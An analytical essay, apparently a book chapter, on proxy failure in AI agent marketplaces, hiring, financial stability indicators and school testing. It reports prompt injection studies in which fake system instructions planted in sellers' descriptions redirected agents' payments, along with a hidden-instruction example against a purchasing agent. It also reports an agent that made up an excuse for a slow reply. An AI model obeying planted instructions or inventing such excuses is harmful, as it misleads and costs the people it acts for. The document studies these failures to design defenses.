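Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The customers wanted particular dishes from a Mexican restaurant, or particular jobs from a contractor, along with extras such as outdoor seating. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement. The agents had to ask about prices and extras.

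When the researchers gave each customer agent the three businesses that best matched its request, two of the AI models came very close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did less well when they had to search for themselves, but the stronger models still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. Asking businesses questions evidently helped the agents, and few people would phone several restaurants to ask about seating.

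Lengthening the list of search results from three businesses to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65 percent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. They hardly ever chose the third. This does no harm if the offers are equally good. But once businesses learn that agents buy this way, they have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food. Reply time becomes a proxy that businesses compete on, though no customer asked for faster replies.

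### Failing to refuse

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another, as buyers and as sellers, over 50 real products such as cars, electronics and houses. Each buyer had one of five budgets, and the lowest was 20 percent below what the seller had paid. No sale at that budget could satisfy both sides' instructions, so refusing was the only correct answer.

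Some agents agreed to a deal anyway. Across all budgets, buyers exceeded their limit in 0.4 to 11.8 percent of cases, depending on the model, and sellers sold below cost in 0.3 to 7.9 percent. The weakest models did worst, and with the lowest budget, one small model sold below cost in nearly a fifth of cases.

Buyers with larger budgets bargained less, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller. Some paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The seller then asked for about that amount.

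This makes it harder to regain the benefits of asking why. The school's agent could protect the pupil by explaining the order, but if it also mentions that the school will pay almost anything for safe bars, the wholesaler's agent can charge more. People face the same difficulty, but a clerk who has dealt with a school for years may value the school's trust above the profit from a single sale.

Bansal and colleagues tested a cruder kind of pressure by planting false claims in businesses' self-descriptions. Some descriptions claimed awards the business had never won. Others included text disguised as system instructions, such as a warning that health inspectors had closed a competitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two smaller models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes,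 though a customer may not know which model her agent runs on.

### Bad deals that nobody reported

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents trading real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100, and Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. For a week, their agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

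People were mostly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A human seller might have asked him which snowboard he already had. Another agent made up an excuse for a slow reply, apologizing that it had been busy moving into a new home.

Anthropic also secretly compared models by running four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12.

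The people with weaker agents didn't notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the two models' deals scored 4.05 and 4.06. People also ranked the four markets after seeing their results from all of them. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker one's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

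A customer who doesn't know that she got a bad deal can't complain or switch to another agent, so nobody who could fix the problem hears about it. However, these were volunteers trading small items with colleagues. A company that bought the same part every week could compare past prices and would probably notice if it paid 20 percent too much.

### When one model writes and another reads

A job applicant can use an AI model to write a resume, and an employer can use one to read it. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written resumes from before generative AI became common. They had several models write new versions, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original. Most models strongly preferred their own, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality.

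Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose resumes were written by the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. For example, if an applicant had a 20 percent chance with a self-written resume, a resume from the employer's model would raise it to between 25 and 32 percent. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Models did not consistently rate their own resumes above those written by other models, so some of the advantage may come from a style that many models share.

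The employer's score then partly measures which software an applicant used. A recruiter who had read fifty resumes in the same polished style might become suspicious and phone a few candidates, whereas a model that favors the style would simply score those resumes higher. If applicants learn which model employers use, more of them will adopt it, and employers will learn even less from their resumes about who can do the job.

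This bias is fairly easy to reduce. Telling the model to ignore who or what wrote a resume, or having it vote together with smaller models that recognize their own writing less well, cut its preference for its own resumes over human-written ones by 17 to 63 percent. But an employer has to know about the bias before it can try either fix, and rejected applicants are unlikely to know why they were turned down.

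### People who don't look either

A fair comparison is between agents and the clerks that organizations actually have. A clerk who handles 200 orders a day and needs three minutes to check each one properly would take ten hours to check them all. She will approve most of them without a proper check, possibly including the order for almond bars.

Human review is sometimes little more than a signature. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report, but if it is accurate, replacing those doctors with an agent that read each patient's file would have added judgment.

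An agent can check every order, record why it accepted a substitute, and pass on the whole file instead of a summary, but it may still make poor use of that information. In the research records that He examined, agents that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next step only 57 percent of the time, although some of those results were probably not worth mentioning.

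Disputes can also last longer when pursuing them takes little effort. Suppose a hospital's staff need half an hour to appeal each claim an insurer refuses. They will let many small refusals go, including unfair ones. An agent could appeal every refusal with almost no effort, which would help patients whose claims deserved payment. But if the insurer's agent can reject appeals just as easily, the two could argue indefinitely. In Zhu and colleagues' study, some buyers kept asking for discounts until they reached the 30-round limit, long after the seller had named its lowest price. Tired people would have given up or asked a manager to settle it.

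### Limits, checks and human review

The simplest remedy is to limit what an agent can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that an agent never pass on more authority than it received, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that authority must stay contained each time one agent delegates to another. The book gives the invented example of a purchasing agent that can spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A seller's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable. The agent follows them and pays 20 percent above the market price forty times before the monthly review.

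If every order was at the limit, the company overpaid by about 333,000 rupees. With a limit of 10,000 rupees per order, two orders a day and a daily review, it would have lost about 3,300 rupees before someone could step in. The company would also need a limit on total spending, or the agent could place more orders.

Software outside the agent can enforce such limits. A payment system that declined anything over budget would have stopped every overspend in Zhu and colleagues' study. But limits contain the damage from a misunderstanding without correcting the misunderstanding. The almond bars were within the school's budget, and the school can't limit what the wholesaler's agent offers.

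Independent verification can catch some misunderstandings. The book suggests that at least one agent in every chain check the request against an outside source. The timing of the check makes a large difference. Suppose each of ten handoffs loses 3 percent of requests, and one check restores nine-tenths of those lost so far. A check after the fifth handoff would reduce the final loss from 26 percent to 15 percent, while one after the tenth would reduce it to under 3 percent, provided the mistakes were still reversible.

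The check works only if the checker can see the original need. Comparing the delivery with the wholesaler's invoice would confirm only that 60 boxes of almond bars had arrived as agreed. To check that the bars are safe, the school would have to compare their ingredients with its own allergy records, which it may have good reasons not to share with suppliers.

That leaves the cases that need a person. The book offers a formula for how many actions to review. If a is the share that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review and h the harm an unreviewed action does by itself, then

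expected cost per action = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β measures how far unreviewed errors spread into later actions. Suppose a review costs $1 and β is 1.5. If h is 30 cents, the cheapest policy is to review about 22 percent of actions, although no single review would seem worth its cost. If h is 80 cents, it is to review about 92 percent, and above $1 it is to review everything. The values are invented, and the model covers only one organization. A wholesaler that used it might leave out the harm to a pupil at somebody else's school.

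Organizations usually want people to review only the exceptions. This saves time, but the system has to recognize an exception, and the sale of the almond bars looked ordinary to both agents. Reviewers therefore also need to see some deals that seem ordinary, chosen at random. If 1 percent of 10,000 monthly deals are bad, a sample of 200 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 17 hours. They would miss nearly all of the hundred bad deals, but they could reveal a problem that the agents' own records don't show. For that, the reviewer needs time to read each deal and a way to call someone at the other organization.

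## Can anyone see the drift when every indicator looks healthy?

A company can check its agents by reading a random sample of their deals. Checking a whole financial system is harder, because every firm keeps its own records and nobody sees them all. In March 2006, the executive board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy, had to judge the financial system from the available indicators, most of which looked good.

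According to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006), the directors agreed that banks had spread credit risk among more investors. They thought this had "helped to make the banking and overall financial system more resilient and stable." But they warned that no severe downturn had fully tested these markets, and that supervisors had too little information to tell how much risk banks had shed or where it had gone. The directors named subprime mortgages as the main area of concern in housing, but thought trouble in the weaker parts of the market was unlikely to threaten the whole system.

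Two weeks later, the near-term outlook for stability was "as good as it gets", according to the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report* (2006). By the end of 2007, it was clear that much of the risk had ended up on the balance sheets of major financial firms. *What happened to risk dispersion?* concludes that these firms had largely moved risks among their own business lines and had concentrated them unintentionally.

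### How safe parts make an unsafe whole

Suppose a bank's mortgage department sells $100 million of loans to an investment fund, and the bank's treasury promises to lend to the fund if its other lenders stop lending. The mortgage department's risk report improves because the loans are off its books. The fund reports that it holds highly rated securities, and the treasury reports a fee for a promise it doesn't expect to have to keep. If the loans go bad and the fund's lenders leave, the bank takes the loss. The three reports combined would not show this risk, because each covers only its own part of the deal.

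Totals for the whole system can also mislead, because supervisors calculate them from the same proxies. Before the crisis, a bank that just met the American capital rule could swap its mortgages for AAA securities backed by similar mortgages and then have two and a half times the capital it needed. If every bank did this, the system's average would rise just as much. Some of the improvement would be real, since whoever held the lower-ranked securities would take the first losses. But the holder might be another bank, and the AAA rating might be wrong.

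Market prices were not much help either, because traders shared the general optimism about house prices. As late as April 2007, Kota reported in *Financial conditions remain strong, but risks on rise* that volatility was remarkably low and investors were demanding little extra return for taking risks. The IMF warned, however, that investors might be underestimating those risks.

To detect the drift when every indicator looks healthy, someone has to compare the indicators with information from outside the chain. That information can come from a second test, a random sample of cases, a measure of how firms fail together, or the real outcome once it is known.

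### A test that nobody teaches to

In the 1990s, students in Texas had to pass a state test called the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the scores also affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to only a sample of students, with no consequences for them or their schools.

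Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on students' race or ethnicity, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The NAEP gains were about the same as those in the country as a whole. The gap between Black and white students shrank quickly on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP.

The state test exaggerated the gain in Texas children's reading by a factor of two or three, but they were still reading a little better, so this was not proxy failure in the strict sense. It would be if test preparation took so much time from other subjects that students learned less overall, which a reading test can't show.

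Klein and colleagues did not know the cause, but thought it plausible that many schools had drilled students on the kinds of questions they expected. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's looked much the same. The researchers had become suspicious after giving three tests of their own to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 schools, a few weeks after the state test.

| Tests compared | Correlation across students | Correlation across school averages |
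|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers' tests | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| The state test and one of the researchers' tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Averaging over a school's students removes much of their individual luck, so school averages should agree more closely across tests than individual scores do. The averages on the researchers' own tests did. But a school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its average on the researchers' tests, even though Texas used the state test to judge schools. We would expect this if some schools drilled for the state test much harder than others. The 20 schools were all in one part of Texas and weren't a representative sample. In a 2005 reply to a critic, Klein and colleagues stressed that their main evidence was the statewide comparison.

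A second test can also be hard to interpret. Klein and colleagues worked at RAND, a research institute where another team had recently used NAEP scores to praise Texas. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how the two teams seemed to contradict each other shortly before a presidential election. Both teams had some support, because Texas did improve much faster than the rest of the country in fourth-grade math. If scores on two tests diverge, the state test may cover material that the national one leaves out.

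NAEP results also depend on who takes the test. Mississippi's scores rose after reforms that made some weak readers repeat third grade, and critics argued that this raised the fourth-grade average by keeping those children out of it. In *Last post on the estimated effects of Mississippi school reforms* (2026), Noah Spencer replies that most of them repeat only one year and then take the test. This answers that objection, but the children are then a year older and have had an extra year of school, so the fourth-grade average could rise even if children of the same age read no better than before.

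Two tests can also agree. The Texas Education Agency's *Reinforcing National Trends and State Assessment Data, Texas 2024 NAEP Results Highlight* (2025) reported that NAEP had confirmed the current state test's results. The agency was vouching for its own test, but anyone can check the comparison.

### Following a loan from end to end

Most institutions have no equivalent of NAEP, but investigators can pick finished cases at random and trace each back to its beginning. In 2005 a supervisor could have picked 300 securitized mortgages, phoned the borrowers' employers, checked who lived in the houses, and compared the answers with what sellers had told investors.

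If sellers had misdescribed one loan in ten, a sample of 300 loans would usually have put the rate between about 7 and 13 percent. Checking the sample at four hours a loan would have taken 1,200 hours, which is very little for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Piskorski and colleagues found misreporting on roughly this scale by matching existing records, but only after the crisis.

The sample must be random, or investigators must know how it differs from the whole. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tried to estimate the share of scam accounts on a messaging service. Its experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a queue where flagged accounts were far more common than on the service as a whole. The experts judged 31.9 percent to be scams. After the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble all accounts, the estimate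 fell to 3.0 percent.

Meta also had three cheaper substitutes for expert review, two of which used language models. They did well on flagged accounts, but after reweighting they caught only 17 to 32 percent of scams, so Meta rejected all three. (Meta slightly altered the published figures to protect confidential data, and even the 3 percent is an estimate.)

A sample of mortgages would still have missed the danger in re-pooling, which could turn a small rise in defaults into ruinous losses on the securities at the end of the chain. Investigators would have had to trace each loan forward into those securities as well as back to the borrower. They would also have needed the records of every firm that had handled the loan, which private researchers can seldom access.

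### Measuring how firms fail together

Banks usually measure their own risk by value at risk, or VaR. If a bank's weekly VaR at the 95 percent level is $10 million, it should lose more than that in only one week out of twenty. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, apply the same idea to the whole financial system, and ask how much worse its VaR gets when a particular firm is in trouble:

ΔCoVaR = the system's VaR when the firm is in distress − the system's VaR when the firm is having a typical week

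Distress here means that the firm's loss equals its own VaR. If losses follow bell curves, the calculation at the 95 percent level is simple:

ΔCoVaR = 1.645 × correlation between the firm and the system × the system's volatility

The firm's own volatility drops out. The table compares two banks when the system's weekly volatility is 3 percent.

| Bank | Its own volatility | Correlation with the system | Its own VaR | ΔCoVaR |
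|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm but closely tied to the rest | 2% | 0.8 | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Volatile but separate | 6% | 0.2 | 9.9% | 1.0% |

A supervisor who looked only at each bank's own VaR would worry about the volatile bank, even though the calm bank's bad weeks coincide with much more trouble elsewhere. A measure that captures this link can also identify small firms that are dangerous as a group because they all hold the same assets. But it can't distinguish a firm that spreads losses to others from one that merely suffers from the same bad investments, as the hedge funds did in August 2007.

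Timing is a bigger problem, because current readings of ΔCoVaR were low during the credit boom of 2003 to 2006. Adrian and Brunnermeier attribute this to a paradox in which firms feel safe and take more risk when markets are calm. They therefore built a forward-looking version that predicts a firm's future ΔCoVaR from features such as its size, its borrowing and its reliance on short-term loans. This version was relatively high during the boom.

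Calculated from data up to the end of 2006, the forward measure explained more than a third of the differences between firms' ΔCoVaR in the crisis, while forecasts based on firms' own VaR explained none. This is a good result for a forecast two years ahead, but identifying the firms that would be most closely tied to a crisis is easier than predicting that one would happen. Nobody had the measure in 2006, either. The paper first appeared on September 5, 2008, ten days before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, so the measure's designers already knew a lot about what had gone wrong.

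Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, tested whether each of 19 measures of systemic risk, including CoVaR, could predict downturns in the American economy using only earlier data. A few could, especially the volatility of financial firms' shares, and an index that combined the measures did better. The measures were also better at predicting unusually bad outcomes than ordinary ones. But a measure based on volatility probably works best once trouble has begun, since volatility stays low while risk builds up. A correct warning can also look wrong afterwards, if a central bank responds by cutting interest rates in time to prevent the recession.

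Giglio and colleagues left out stress tests because the records were too short. A stress test calculates what a specified shock, such as a 25 percent fall in house prices, would do to each bank, however unlikely the shock seems. It can therefore give a warning even in a calm market, but only for the shocks its designers choose.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still passing their regulator's stress test in 2008, months before the government took them over. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator had never updated the test's model of defaults and had assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The test was thus another proxy based on the same optimistic assumptions.

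Testing banks one at a time also misses how they affect each other. Suppose ten banks each hold $100 of the same securities. Seven have $4 of capital and three have $2.50. If prices fall by 3 percent, the test predicts three failures. But if those three then sell everything and push prices down another 2 points, the other seven will have lost $5 each and will fail too.

### Waiting for the real outcome

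Some goals can be measured only after a delay. Meta runs experiments to find out whether product changes affect how much money it fails to collect, but it takes at least 60 days to learn which bills go unpaid. Meta's staff therefore built a model to predict the result immediately. Darmon and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the eventual outcomes of 27 changes tested in 22 past experiments.

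The model was poor at predicting individual cases but much better on average. It got the direction of the effect right for 23 of the 27 changes. Meta now uses it to decide whether an effect is good or bad, and waits for the real figures when the exact size matters. In two of the six applications the paper describes, the checks led Meta to reject every proxy it had considered.

A proxy that passes such a test can still fail later. About 300 experiments a year now rely on the nonpayment model. If Meta keeps the changes with the best predictions, it will also tend to keep those where the model is too optimistic, just as the top-scoring of ten projects is usually worse than its score. Meta therefore has to keep testing the model on new experiments, especially on the changes it chose because of the model.

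The longer the delay, the less this method helps. It took two years to find out how badly a default model like Rajan and colleagues' would do on loans made in 2004, and by then lenders had been making similar loans for another two years. A high school would have to wait even longer to learn whether its graduates had done well in their careers.

### Won't the new indicator become a target too?

If a second test counts, people will prepare for it, and it may become unreliable like the first. NAEP is partly protected because each student answers only some of the questions, trained outsiders usually run the test, and no teacher or school gets a score. Students may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count, but this shouldn't distort the trend as long as their effort stays about the same.

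Changing the questions also helps. Suppose a school gets hold of last year's 50 questions and drills its students on them. The drill covers the whole test if the state reuses those questions, but only two or three questions on average if the state picks 50 at random each year from a secret pool of 1,000. However, teachers and parents can't object to a bad question if they never see it.

Keeping the stakes low is harder, because a measure is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting on it raises the stakes. Klein and colleagues suggest judging schools by tests that outsiders give to a sample of students. That would be better than using the state test, but schools would then have a reason to prepare for the new tests.

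It might be safer to count a bad result against the proxy instead of the school. If the gap between the two tests keeps widening, the state could rewrite its own test or stop using it to evaluate teachers. Teachers would then gain little by preparing students for the second test. State officials might still want good results, so someone independent should run the second test. The auditors in Gujarat became more honest under rules that stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

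These protections slow an indicator's decay but don't prevent it. Still, an audit only has to stay reliable long enough to reveal that the main indicator has drifted.

### Who is watching AI?

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most of these authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. They lacked data and common definitions. A main concern was that many firms might depend on the same few suppliers. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system as a whole, also warned about firms relying on similar models.

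Counting suppliers is a reasonable start, but the risk could grow even while the count looks healthy, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Supervisors could give the same 500 invented loan applications to every large lender's system and compare the decisions. If the systems wrongly approved the same applicants, having many suppliers would do little to reduce the risk.

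Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence well beyond finance. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of the widely read or watched material is made by people. In politics, they would track AI's role in writing policy, and the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

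Most of these measures count how much AI does, which is a proxy for how much control people have lost. A company could let AI make most of its purchases while its managers remained able to overrule any of them, and tax laws were hard to understand long before AI. In a more direct test, similar to a fire drill, officials would pick some automated decisions at random, have the responsible person order a change, and record how long it took and whether the change lasted. If changes took longer each year, or systems reverted to their old behavior more often, people would be losing control even if every other indicator was improving.

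### Telling drift from noise

A gap between two measures of the same thing suggests drift if it keeps widening in the same direction. A gap alone isn't evidence of drift, because two measures never agree exactly. Darmon and colleagues use a statistic called Cochran's Q to check whether disagreements are larger than chance would produce. It adds up the squared disagreements after dividing each by its expected random variance. For the nonpayment model, chance alone should have given about 25, and the actual value was 22.6, so there was no sign that the proxy worked better in some experiments than in others. Detecting drift would also require ordering the disagreements by date and looking for a trend.

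How soon a trend shows up depends on its speed and on the size of the random error. If the gap grows by d a year and each audit has a typical error of s, the growth reaches twice its own typical error after

2√2 × s/d years

In Texas, the gap between the two reading tests grew by roughly 0.06 standard deviations a year.

| Growth of the gap per year | Wait if each audit's typical error is 0.04 | Wait if it is 0.02 |
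|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.02 | 5.7 years | 2.8 years |

Halving the random error requires testing about four times as many students. Regular audits also matter. NAEP tested fourth-grade reading in 1994 and not again until 1998, so the schedule probably delayed the discovery in Texas more than random error did.

Mild optimization tends to produce slow drift, which takes longest to detect in a single institution. But if many institutions drift the same way, an auditor can detect it sooner by combining their results. Suppose the gap grows by 0.1 standard deviations at each of 400 schools, and an auditor tests 25 students at each school before and after. At any one school, the typical random error is 0.28, nearly three times the drift, so no principal would see anything unusual. Across all 400 schools, the error falls to about 0.014, and the drift is about seven times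 as large. Shared drift is dangerous because it doesn't average out across institutions as random error does, but this also makes it easier to detect in their combined results.

Even then, a widening gap shows only that the two measures have diverged, since Texas might have been teaching something valuable that NAEP didn't test. To find out, someone would have to ask a few of the students to read.
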